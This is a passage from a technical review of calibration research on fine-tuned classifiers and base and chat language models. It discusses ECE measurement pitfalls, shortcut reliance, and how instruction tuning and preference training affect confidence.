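Calibration is difficult when the new data come from a very different source, because no remedy can predict how far accuracy will fall. The safest approach is to label some examples from the new source and fit the temperature on those. A few hundred are probably enough, since the temperature is a single number. Where no labels are available, joint training with hidden words has the best results, but they depended on tuning with labelled data from the new source. Label smoothing is simpler and worked well on HellaSWAG, but it caused underconfidence on familiar data.

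LoRA was better calibrated than full fine-tuning on SNLI and QQP but much worse on SWAG, so people who use it to save memory should check its calibration on their own task.

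## Whether a low calibration error means reliable predictions

A low ECE does not guarantee reliable predictions. The model may still be at least as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and it may do much worse on data from another source.

### Accuracy as a confounder

A hypothetical sentiment classifier, A, is 100% confident in every answer and right 98% of the time. A second classifier, B, is 95% confident in half its answers and gets 90% of them right. It is 65% confident in the other half and gets 60% of them right. B's average confidence is therefore 80% and its accuracy is 75%.

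| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 2% | 5% |
| AUROC for right against wrong answers (higher is better) | 50% | 70% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0200 | 0.1675 |
| Brier score if confidence always equalled overall accuracy | 0.0196 | 0.1875 |

A has the lower ECE, but nobody could use its confidence to find its errors. Checking only the less confident half of B's answers would catch four fifths of B's errors. AUROC reflects this difference.

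The Brier score here is the squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. It is a proper score, so a model gets the best expected result by giving the true probabilities. But higher accuracy also improves the score, and A's Brier score is about an eighth of B's. It is fairer to compare each classifier's score with the one it would get by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. A's score is slightly worse than that baseline, and B's is about 11% better.

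Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, state the problem in general terms. If a model gives every answer the confidence $q$, and its accuracy $a$ is lower than $q$, then

$$\text{ECE} = q - a$$

If a model's confidence stays the same, each extra point of accuracy lowers ECE by a point. In tests of large language models, differences in accuracy were negatively correlated with differences in ECE (−0.67 over 40 comparisons).

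They propose three ways to control for accuracy. The first keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The second reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. If the two accuracies are 90% and 60%, its right answers get a weight of 0.67 and its wrong answers a weight of 4. The third has both models rate the same candidate answers. The model with the lower ECE still had it under all three controls in only 28% of 120 cases.

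These reversals are weaker evidence than they look, because the controls can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose one model is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time, while another is 70% confident and right 60% of the time. Their ECEs are 0% and 10%. If we reweight the first model's answers to an accuracy of 60%, its confidence is still 90%, so its ECE rises to 30% and the ranking reverses. Keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong can distort calibration in a similar way, since it also selects answers by whether they were right.

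A cleaner method is to compare cases where accuracy is the same. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on subtypes missing from their training data, such as a new breed for a classifier that labels dogs, and on familiar images with distortions such as blur. It set each distortion to the severity that reduced accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. Confidence fell by 17.3 points on the distorted images but by only 9.9 on the new subtypes.

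None of the main comparisons between pretrained and older or randomly initialized classifiers matched the models on accuracy. Xiao and colleagues used a ranking measure, RPP, and Roschewitz and colleagues used Brier scores, but both measures also depend on accuracy. Desai and Durrett reported only accuracy and ECE. Their HellaSWAG results come closest to a matched comparison, because on that dataset BERT was much better calibrated than the older models at a similar accuracy.

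Hendrycks and colleagues argued that pretraining may not improve image classifiers' accuracy, citing results from networks trained to resist images altered to fool them. These networks scored 87.3% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images without pretraining and 87.1% with it. Their calibration experiment used different networks, so this result may not apply there.

Even so, accuracy probably can't explain their CIFAR-100 result. Pretraining cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by three quarters. If calibration error were proportional to the error rate, the pretrained network would have had to make a quarter as many mistakes. A larger network of the same design, trained from scratch, had an error rate of 19%, so the pretrained one would have needed an error rate of about 5%, which is implausible for this design on a task with 100 classes.

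### Bins and small test sets

Chance variation within bins gives even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE above zero. If $N$ predictions fall evenly into $B$ bins, and the model is right with probability $p$ in each, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is roughly

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)B}{N}}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and 10 bins, this gives 4.5% for 500 test examples, 1.4% for 5,000 and 0.45% for 50,000. With 15 bins and 500 examples, it gives 5.5%. The value is usually lower for fine-tuned classifiers, because most of their predictions have confidence near 100%, where accuracy varies less by chance.

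Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias in ECE by simulating a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence was spread like that of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. They computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins on samples of 200 examples. Over a million repetitions, ECE was consistently well above zero. The bias was most severe for perfectly calibrated models, so where pretrained models are better calibrated, it should make their advantage look smaller.

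Using too few bins causes the opposite error. Suppose a model is 95% confident in half its answers and right on 85% of them, and 65% confident in the rest and right on 75%. With two bins, its ECE is 10%. With one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is zero.

Calibration errors can also cancel inside a single bin when predictions have similar confidence but different chances of being right. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) found this in question answering. Temperature scaling lowered ECE and put every answer's confidence between 10% and 50%, but the scores were little help in deciding which answers to trust.

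Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set, and that bins holding equal numbers of predictions are less biased than bins of equal width. Binning also affects which recalibration method gets chosen. When they used ECE to pick one of three methods for each of ten networks, the standard version picked the best method for only three networks. Their alternative, which uses as many equal-sized bins as possible while accuracy still rises from one bin to the next, picked the best method for seven.

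Adding test examples reduces the bias in estimated ECE only slowly. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that the best number of bins grows as the cube root of the number of test examples, and that the bias shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bias takes about eight times as many examples. According to Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, no method can estimate ECE with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about the data. They propose a measure without bins that compares predictions whose confidence values are next to each other.

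Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested Tev1-0.8B, a small model that returns probabilities over a list of options, on 300 sentence pairs from SNLI. Its ECE was 3.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 8%. The estimate is near the bottom of the interval, probably because the interval comes from resampling the same 300 examples, which adds noise that tends to raise ECE. On a test set of this size, differences of one or two points between classifiers mean little.

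### The Reliability Paradox

Even a precise ECE can't show why a classifier gives the right answers. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) asked whether well-calibrated classifiers rely more on shortcuts, superficial cues such as keywords or punctuation that correlate with a label in the training data. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and BART for up to three epochs on eight tasks and averaged the results of five runs.

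Bihani and Rayz look for shortcuts in two stages. They first identify the three words in each text that most influenced the prediction, using integrated gradients. This technique starts from a blank input, moves towards the real text in small steps and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each word along the way.

The second step finds the words most closely tied to each label $y$ in the dataset, using local mutual information:

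$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

A word scores highly for a label if it is common and makes that label much more likely than usual. For example, if 25% of all news articles are about world affairs, but 80% of articles containing "minister" are, the natural logarithm of 0.80/0.25 is 1.16. The score is that number multiplied by how often the word and the label occur together. A prediction counts as shortcut-based when its most influential words score in the top 5% for the predicted label.

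The table gives the percentage of shortcut-based predictions, followed by ECE in percent. The first four tasks have two labels and the others have more. Hate, Irony, Emotion and Sentiment are collections of tweets, and TREC contains questions labeled by the type of answer they require.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | ALBERT | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.7 / 11 | 59.2 / 15 | 54.1 / 22 | 51.3 / 16 | 54.0 / 22 |
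| Hate | 95.4 / 36 | 91.6 / 37 | 95.4 / 48 | 91.7 / 42 | 94.3 / 47 |
| Irony | 71.7 / 15 | 83.8 / 14 | 86.1 / 35 | 80.0 / 29 | 72.2 / 31 |
| SST-2 | 88.9 / 44 | 84.5 / 45 | 84.9 / 47 | 85.0 / 44 | 83.8 / 45 |
| AG News | 97.2 / 1 | 95.5 / 1 | 96.5 / 1 | 92.1 / 1 | 95.9 / 1 |
| Emotion | 77.6 / 9 | 71.4 / 11 | 75.1 / 3 | 79.4 / 8 | 68.5 / 4 |
| Sentiment | 80.5 / 2 | 72.9 / 3 | 75.3 / 9 | 84.8 / 4 | 76.9 / 6 |
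| TREC | 97.4 / 39 | 84.5 / 11 | 95.2 / 3 | 93.6 / 5 | 91.2 / 2 |

Bihani and Rayz found that more than half of every model's predictions on every task were shortcut-based. They conclude that models with lower ECE, such as BERT and RoBERTa, tend to rely more on shortcuts than models with higher ECE, such as DeBERTa and BART.

The table supports this only weakly. On AG News, all five models had the same ECE. On the other seven tasks, a higher share of shortcut-based predictions went with lower ECE on three and higher ECE on four. BERT on TREC had the highest share of these predictions and by far the highest ECE. Averaged over the tasks, DeBERTa made more shortcut-based predictions than RoBERTa (82.8% against 80.4%).

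Bihani and Rayz base their conclusion on a trade-off score, which is F1 (a measure of accuracy) divided by the share of shortcut-based predictions. A low score can mean many shortcuts or poor accuracy. BERT and RoBERTa had the lowest ECEs on Irony, but their trade-off scores imply F1 values of only 0.39 and 0.34. If F1 was averaged over both labels, a classifier could score about the same by giving nearly every tweet the same label. These two models had apparently not learned the task, and a model with little confidence in any of its answers can't be very overconfident.

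The SST-2 figures are also suspicious. The models' F1 was between 0.90 and 0.95, so they were right on at least about nine reviews in ten, yet their ECEs were between 44% and 47%. That would require a confidence close to 50% on almost every review, the opposite of what Dan and Roth, and Chen and colleagues, found on the same dataset. The calculation may always have used the probability of the "positive" label as the confidence, even when the model predicted "negative". This would fit the high ECEs on all four two-label tasks, but the paper doesn't show whether it is what happened.

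The strongest result is on AG News, where 92% to 97% of predictions were shortcut-based and ECE was 1%. A classifier can therefore rely heavily on label-related words and still have a low ECE. These words aren't necessarily bad evidence. In the paper's example of a shortcut, the word "awesome" marks a review as positive. But such words sometimes mislead, as when a classifier labelled an article about relations between the United States and "oil-rich Venezuela" as business news instead of world news.

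Bihani and Rayz did not test their classifiers on data from new sources, so they could not show that the shortcuts fail there. They also trained no models from scratch, so we can't tell from their results whether pretraining makes shortcuts more or less common.

### How a shortcut can be calibrated and then fail

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) explains the mechanism with chest X-rays. The task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. In the paper's training data, 75% of the images with pneumothorax showed a drain, compared with 25% of those without it.

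Suppose chest X-rays with and without pneumothorax are equally common, and a classifier uses only the presence of a drain. It predicts pneumothorax when it finds a drain and no pneumothorax when it doesn't, always with 75% confidence. At one hospital, each prediction is right 75% of the time, so the classifier's ECE is zero. At a second hospital, where drains have nothing to do with the diagnosis, it would be right only half the time with the same confidence, and its ECE would be 25%. Temperature scaling on held-out images from the first hospital would change nothing, because the classifier is already calibrated there.

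Cross-entropy training pushes a classifier towards this state, because the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies within any group that the network can recognize. If disease is more common in one group of images than in another, the network will learn a different starting estimate for each.

Kina and Petersen's DenseNet, which started from ImageNet weights, had an AUROC of 0.995 on images that showed both a drain and disease or neither. On images with only one of the two, the AUROC was 0.226, far worse than chance, because the network usually ranked healthy patients with drains as more likely to be sick than sick patients without them. Recalibrating its predictions separately for patients with and without drains, as though disease were equally common in both groups, brought the AUROC to 0.73 on both sets of images, so the network had evidently kept some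 useful information about the lungs. But this correction requires knowing which images contain a drain, and it lowers the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73 on images where drains predict disease correctly.

Delaunay found the same kind of failure in text. HANS is a set of sentence pairs that tests whether models rely on a common shortcut, assuming that one sentence entails another if it contains all the other's words. For example, "The nurse near the boy smiled" doesn't entail "The boy smiled". Tev1-0.8B had an ECE of 3.7% on SNLI and 21.3% on HANS. Its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 66.3%, but its average confidence rose slightly, from 84.8% to 87.6%. Larger models relied on the shortcut much less. The 4-billion-weight version of Tev1 was right on 93.3% of HANS pairs and had an ECE of 3.0%.

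Fitting a temperature on HANS itself lowered the small model's ECE to 4.2%, but it did little to help find the model's mistakes, because temperature scaling doesn't change how two-label predictions rank by confidence. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was only 0.677 on HANS, compared with 0.843 on SNLI.

A network can be confident while relying on a shortcut, and comparing it with other networks can reveal this. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) trained several networks to recognize handwritten digits whose colour gave away the answer. When every training image had the colour cue, the networks were fully confident on virtually all test images but disagreed, and accuracy was 41%, compared with 95% when only half the images had the cue. Such disagreement could serve as a warning sign, but it may be less useful for fine-tuned language models, since Xiao and colleagues suspected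 that ensemble members starting from the same pretrained weights make very similar predictions.

### Calibration and the reasons for a prediction

A good reply to Bihani and Rayz is that calibration measures only whether a model's confidence matches how often its predictions are right, not the reasons for those predictions. The classifier that relies on chest drains is perfectly calibrated in its own hospital. A model can therefore have a low ECE while relying heavily on shortcuts, but it is a mistake to assume that a low ECE on familiar data will carry over to new data.

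Tests on new sources can show that a low calibration error was misleading, as HellaSWAG did for Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa. But they reveal only shortcuts that fail in the new source. If "not" usually marks a contradiction in both SNLI and MNLI, a classifier that relies on it will look well calibrated on both.

An ECE averaged over several diseases can also hide poor calibration for one of them on new data. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested chest X-ray classifiers on images from a different collection. A ResNet's ECE for detecting fluid around the lungs rose from 10.0% to 18.1%, but calibration did not change in the same way for every disease.

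Someone who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it by collecting examples in which the cue and the label disagree, such as X-rays of healthy patients with chest drains. Comparing ECE for familiar images with and without a drain is not enough, because a classifier that relies on the drain can be perfectly calibrated on both groups.

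## What carried over to base language models and what did not

From 2022 on, much of the research on calibration moved from fine-tuned classifiers to large language models. A new claim became common, that base models are well calibrated and that training them to be chat assistants makes their calibration worse. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token of a text. Developers usually turn it into a chat model in two stages. Instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning) continues training with cross-entropy on example requests and responses. Preference training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of response that people rate highly. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second network learns to predict people's ratings and the language model is trained to write responses that this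 network scores highly.

This seems similar to what He, Chen and Zhu found in RoBERTa, which was fairly well calibrated at filling in hidden words but overconfident on new text after fine-tuning. The findings are only partly similar, because the newer studies measured different probabilities and preference training causes overconfidence in a different way.

### Choosing among lettered answers

The main early evidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested four Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion weights. Each prompt contained a question, a list of lettered options and the word "Answer:". The model's prediction was the letter with the highest probability, and its confidence was that probability.

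The largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a big collection of tests from many contributors, on MMLU's exam questions, and on two harder sets, LogiQA (logic puzzles) and TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt began with five solved questions from the same test. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the tasks in BIG Bench. So high accuracy combined with high confidence in everything, which Chen and colleagues had suspected was the cause of low ECE in fine-tuned classifiers, can't be the explanation here.

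Calibration depended heavily on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell a great deal and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 solved examples in the prompt did not help. The same model was well calibrated when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Its probabilities were therefore a good guide for choosing among concrete options, but less reliable for judging whether any of them was right.

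### The opposite result for T5, BART and GPT-2

Two years earlier, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* had asked whether the text-generating models T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no". The models were often overconfident, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. For example, when asked what produces oxygen and sugar, T5 gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and the right answer, "photosynthesis", 0.00.

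The two studies read the probabilities in different ways. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* used the probability of the whole answer text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and rescaled it over the candidate answers:

$$P_N(\hat{Y} \mid X) = \frac{P(\hat{Y} \mid X)}{\sum_{Y'} P(Y' \mid X)}$$

This makes the result sensitive to wording. For a question about someone who had practised for months for a driving test, the right answer, "devoted", had a probability of 0.04, while its synonym "dedicated" had 0.94. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by using letters as answers, since a letter has no synonyms.

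Of the models tested, only GPT-2 is a base language model by the usual definition, since T5 and BART learned mainly by repairing damaged text. The paper's most negative finding is about UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on question-answering datasets. Its probabilities barely correlated with whether its answers were right. UnifiedQA is closer to a fine-tuned classifier than to a base model, so part of the paper's negative result probably reflects the same overconfidence after fine-tuning that Kong and colleagues found in BERT, and so the two results conflict less than their titles and abstracts suggest.

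### Calibration before and after chat training

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) made it well known that later training can harm a pretrained model's calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) credits it with first observing that a model that was well calibrated after pretraining became poorly calibrated after RLHF. The observation comes from one model, and outside researchers can't check which part of its later training was responsible because OpenAI has not released the weights.

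*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), a better-known paper from the same month, reports that when GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, against 55% for GPT-3.5. This comparison doesn't bear on this question, because the gap between the two generations of model could come from size, training text or anything else that changed.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* studied open models during pretraining and chat training. For pretraining, the researchers used Pythia, eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. For chat training, they used LLaMA-7B, Meta's base model with 7 billion weights. They measured ECE on predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

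All the Pythia models had an ECE below 10% on ordinary text, and size made little difference. Larger models did clearly better on the Wikipedia names. On MMLU, every Pythia model was only slightly more accurate than guessing. Calibration still improved, with ECE falling steadily as size increased, but only because the larger models were less confident about questions they could not answer.

For instruction tuning, the researchers compared two datasets cut to the same size, at most about 11,000 examples: Alpaca, whose requests and responses were written by an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant, whose conversations were written by volunteers. Three epochs of full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration most on all three tasks. OpenAssistant did less harm. After one epoch on it, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, but its ECE rose quickly in later epochs. The researchers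 attribute the difference between the datasets to the greater variety of the volunteers' conversations, citing t-SNE plots of both.

LLaMA keeps the same output layer throughout, so this experiment could test whether tuning makes a model lose its pretrained calibration, which the work on RoBERTa did not test. LLaMA's ECE on ordinary text rose after instruction tuning, so this loss can occur. LoRA largely prevented it, with ECE often rising by only about a tenth of a percentage point as epochs passed.

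RLHF did no significant further damage to calibration in this study. But the researchers used LoRA for that stage, which they had just found to protect calibration, and they started from the model that fine-tuning on Alpaca had already made less calibrated. Both choices would hide harm caused by RLHF, so the study is weak evidence that RLHF "might not do further harm."

Others have found that preference training does affect calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* measured ECE after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The models were markedly overconfident after DPO, and the paper calls the problem universal across the models and preference methods it tried.

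Fine-tuning probably does not affect calibration the same way in every case. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested LLaVA and Qwen-VL, models that answer questions about images, before and after their final fine-tuning stage. Calibration got worse on some sets of questions but improved on more. LLaVA is an imperfect test, however, because its language model had gone through chat training before it was connected to images, so the version tested before fine-tuning was not a base model.

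### Two ways to become overconfident

BERT is overconfident largely because it is more accurate on the few labelled examples it was trained on than on new text.

Preference training can make a model overconfident even without a gap between training and test performance. Suppose answer A is right for 60% of questions and answer B for 40%, and nothing in a question reveals which is right. If each right answer gets one point, a model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, while a model that always answers A averages 0.60. Training for reward therefore pushes the probability of A toward 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time. More training questions would not help, because always answering A gets the most reward on the whole distribution. Real RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits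 the effect.

In a small side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF version of their own models, trained to be a helpful and harmless assistant, appeared very poorly calibrated. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this. For a choice between two options, that temperature lowers a confidence of 99% to 86% and one of 90% to 71%.

The same temperature worked for the RLHF model on three different tests, but Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa needed a much higher temperature on HellaSWAG than on SWAG. A plausible explanation is that this RLHF run had sharpened the model's probabilities by about the same factor everywhere, while the classifier's overconfidence depended on how hard the new data were. Three tests are too few to establish this, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature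 can't undo.

### From next tokens to whole answers

When a question has lettered options, the answer is a single token, so a base model's next-token probabilities are enough to measure its confidence. Most questions don't have lettered options, and a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so no single token's probability corresponds to the answer.

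*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* handles this by having each model answer a question 50 times and grouping the answers by meaning, using a second language model where simple text matching was not enough. The prediction is the meaning of the largest group, and the confidence is that group's share of the answers. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. The method slightly overstates confidence when the model is very unsure. With ten equally likely answers, the most common one will typically turn up eight or nine times in 50, so the confidence is about 17% instead of 10%.

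Their explanation of why base models should be calibrated in this sense has three steps. The first is a proof that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its confidence can lower its loss. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its favoured meaning 70% and is right 60% of the time. One can adjust it by changing the probability of every string $z$ that has the favoured meaning:

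$$p'(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)\,\mathbb{1}[z \text{ has the favoured meaning}]}$$

Here $c$ is the original confidence and $\tau(c)$ sets the size of the change. With $\tau(0.7) = -0.44$, the favoured strings lose about a third of their weight before rescaling, and the confidence falls from 70% to 60%. If all other meanings are counted as one alternative, the average loss falls from 0.696 to 0.673. A change of this kind can lower the average loss whenever the model is miscalibrated, and only then.

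The second step assumes that pretraining has already found any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, so a finished base model should have none left. The third step is about which improvements are easy. To lower its confidence from 70% to 60%, the model must adjust its first token before it has written the answer, so it must already be able to predict how its own answers will be distributed. The researchers proved only weaker versions of the second and third steps.

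If the explanation is right, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, but preference training may break this calibration because it doesn't minimize cross-entropy. Step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought, may also break it, because a model working through a hard problem can't predict its final answer in advance.

More than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion weights, mostly agree. The questions came from two mathematics collections and two factual ones. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Many of the chat models were not, usually because they were overconfident.

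On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it might make up only a modest share of the 50 samples. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong answers, its most common answer will nearly always be correct, but its confidence will be only 60%.

One study separated the effects of the two stages of chat training by comparing Mistral-7B, a version after instruction tuning, and a version after instruction tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. In LLaMA, by contrast, instruction tuning harmed calibration and RLHF added little further harm. The LLaMA study used three epochs of instruction tuning on a fairly small dataset, which is likely to cause overfitting, and then used LoRA for preference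 training. The two studies also measured different kinds of confidence. Either stage can evidently harm calibration, depending on how it is done.

The researchers tested their explanation more directly on five sizes of Qwen2.5. They trained a small LoRA adapter to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. Where the adapter predicted this distribution well, the model was also well calibrated. The adapter did poorly when models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The test covered only 15 cases on one dataset, and the reasoning cases account for much of the pattern.

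The theory applies to data like the model's pretraining text, so the researchers would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions target misconceptions that are common in that text. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on that set, but their models chose from options that included the right answer, which may be easier than producing it.

### A correlation that is not calibration

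Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, tracked confidence from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning. They trained models from scratch in two sizes, 240 million and 1 billion parameters, on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, then fine-tuned each model for five epochs on the same instruction dataset. For each of 20 benchmarks, they recorded accuracy and the average probability the model gave its chosen answer.

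Fan and colleagues first tested whether models with relatively high confidence on a benchmark after pretraining still had it after fine-tuning. Across the nine mixtures, the average correlation between confidence before and after was about 0.67 for the smaller models and 0.4 for the larger ones. For accuracy, it was about 0.5 for the smaller models and 0.6 for the larger ones. They conclude that fine-tuning rearranges confidence more in larger models, but two sizes and nine mixtures are weak evidence for a trend. A single correlation of 0.4 from nine points has a 95% interval of roughly −0.36 to 0.84, though averaging over many benchmarks removes some of that noise.

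Fan and colleagues also correlated accuracy with confidence across the benchmarks in each category, before and after fine-tuning. They treat this correlation as a measure of calibration, with higher values meaning better calibration. It was about 0.8 for science questions, −0.1 for commonsense and −0.2 for tasks about word and sentence meaning, and barely changed with fine-tuning.

The correlation between accuracy and average confidence across benchmarks doesn't measure calibration. A model with accuracies of 40%, 50% and 60% on three benchmarks and average confidences of 70%, 80% and 90% has a correlation of exactly 1 but is overconfident by 30 points on each. A model with accuracies of 60%, 61% and 62% and average confidences of 62%, 61% and 60% has a correlation of −1, but its confidence is always within two points of its accuracy. Each data point is the average of a whole benchmark, so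 a negative correlation also doesn't support Fan and colleagues' statement that the models were more confident when they were wrong.

The same objection applies to the comparison across stages. If fine-tuning raised every model's confidence by 20 points without changing accuracy, the correlation between confidence before and after would still be 1. So Fan and colleagues can't confirm or refute the claim that later training makes base models overconfident. They do provide evidence that the choice of pretraining text affects confidence and that later training only partly removes this effect. Xiao and colleagues could not test this because they used encoders that were already pretrained.

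Even that result is hard to interpret at this scale. In the smaller models, replacing general web text with text filtered for educational value raised accuracy on natural language inference by 5.0 points and lowered the correlation from 0.68 to −0.12. In the larger models, the same change lowered accuracy by 4.4 points and slightly raised the correlation. The natural language inference category has only four benchmarks, so changes this large could easily be due to chance.

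### The two literatures side by side

| | Fine-tuned classifiers | Base language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the probability covers | A few labels fixed in advance | The next token, or groups of answers with the same meaning |
| Training on the tested task | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples | None, apart from a few examples in the prompt |
| Effect of size | Mixed on familiar data, usually helpful on new sources | Helpful on multiple-choice questions, no trend for whole answers |
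| Effect of new data | Usually higher ECE, mostly from overconfidence | No single training source to depart from; format matters a lot |
| What later does the damage | Fitting a small labelled set almost perfectly | Overfitting in instruction tuning, and training for reward or preference |

The second row explains much of the rest, because only a model trained on the task's labels can overfit them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also points to a difference in when people stop training. Developers of base models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while people who train classifiers care about the error rate and often continue after the loss has begun to rise. In 2017, Guo and colleagues observed a network whose test error fell as its test loss grew. On this account, calibration comes from stopping at the right point, so a classifier whose training stopped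 at the lowest held-out loss should be fairly well calibrated too.

Newer studies disagree about whether larger base models are better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that they were on multiple-choice questions, and so did *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, with some exceptions among the LLaMA models. For whole answers, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found no relation between a base model's accuracy, its stand-in for scale, and its calibration error, and even models with under a billion weights were well calibrated. Perhaps small models mainly have trouble with the format of lettered questions, which would also explain why solved examples in the prompt help. In Dan and Roth's results, larger classifiers had an advantage because they lost less accuracy on data from a new source. That advantage doesn't apply to a base model answering trivia,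 which hasn't been fine-tuned on one source and then tested on another.

Kadavath and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely follows the BERT recipe and gives the most direct evidence on new domains. They added an output layer to the 52-billion-weight base model and fine-tuned all the weights with cross-entropy to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. To make the labels, they had the base model answer each question 30 times. A question with 20 right answers appeared in the training data 20 times labelled "known" and 10 times labelled "not known". They trained one version on trivia questions only and the other on four tasks.

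| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

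The classifier was very well calibrated on trivia but often poorly calibrated on other tasks, as one would expect from Desai and Durrett's work. On the task of guessing a passage's last word, its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. On arithmetic it ranked the questions better than on trivia but had a worse Brier score, so its probabilities were well ordered but too high or too low overall.

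The errors were mostly in the opposite direction from BERT's. Trained only on trivia, the model was underconfident on new tasks, and on the passage task it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. After training on four tasks, it became overconfident on school mathematics, which neither version had been trained on. So although the base model was calibrated on many kinds of question, the classifier built from it still had the familiar problem of poor calibration on new domains. The labels were also better than most, since they recorded how often the model was right rather than a single outcome.

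### What the older studies anticipated

The older studies anticipated the basic pattern, in which a model is calibrated on its pretraining task and less so after further training. He, Chen and Zhu showed both parts of this pattern for RoBERTa, though on two different tasks. The remedies also carried over. LoRA limited the loss of calibration from instruction tuning in LLaMA, as it had for RoBERTa on two of three tasks, and temperature scaling is still a standard baseline. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) compares its method with temperature scaling. Like Desai and Durrett, it tests on questions from the same collection as the training questions and on questions from elsewhere. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pretrained model to correct the confidence of its chat version without changing any weights. He, Chen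 and Zhu's distillation had a similar aim, since it kept the fine-tuned network's word predictions close to the pretrained network's.

Two later papers, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, cite Desai and Durrett as evidence that pretrained language models are calibrated. However, Desai and Durrett tested only fine-tuned classifiers. They found that fine-tuned transformers were better calibrated than older networks, which does not show whether next-token probabilities are calibrated in a model that has had no task training.

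The older studies could not show the effect of preference training, because nobody trained BERT classifiers to maximize reward. Their explanations for overconfidence were too few labels and too many epochs. Gathering more data and stopping earlier could address those causes, but would not prevent overconfidence that comes from rewarding the most likely answer.

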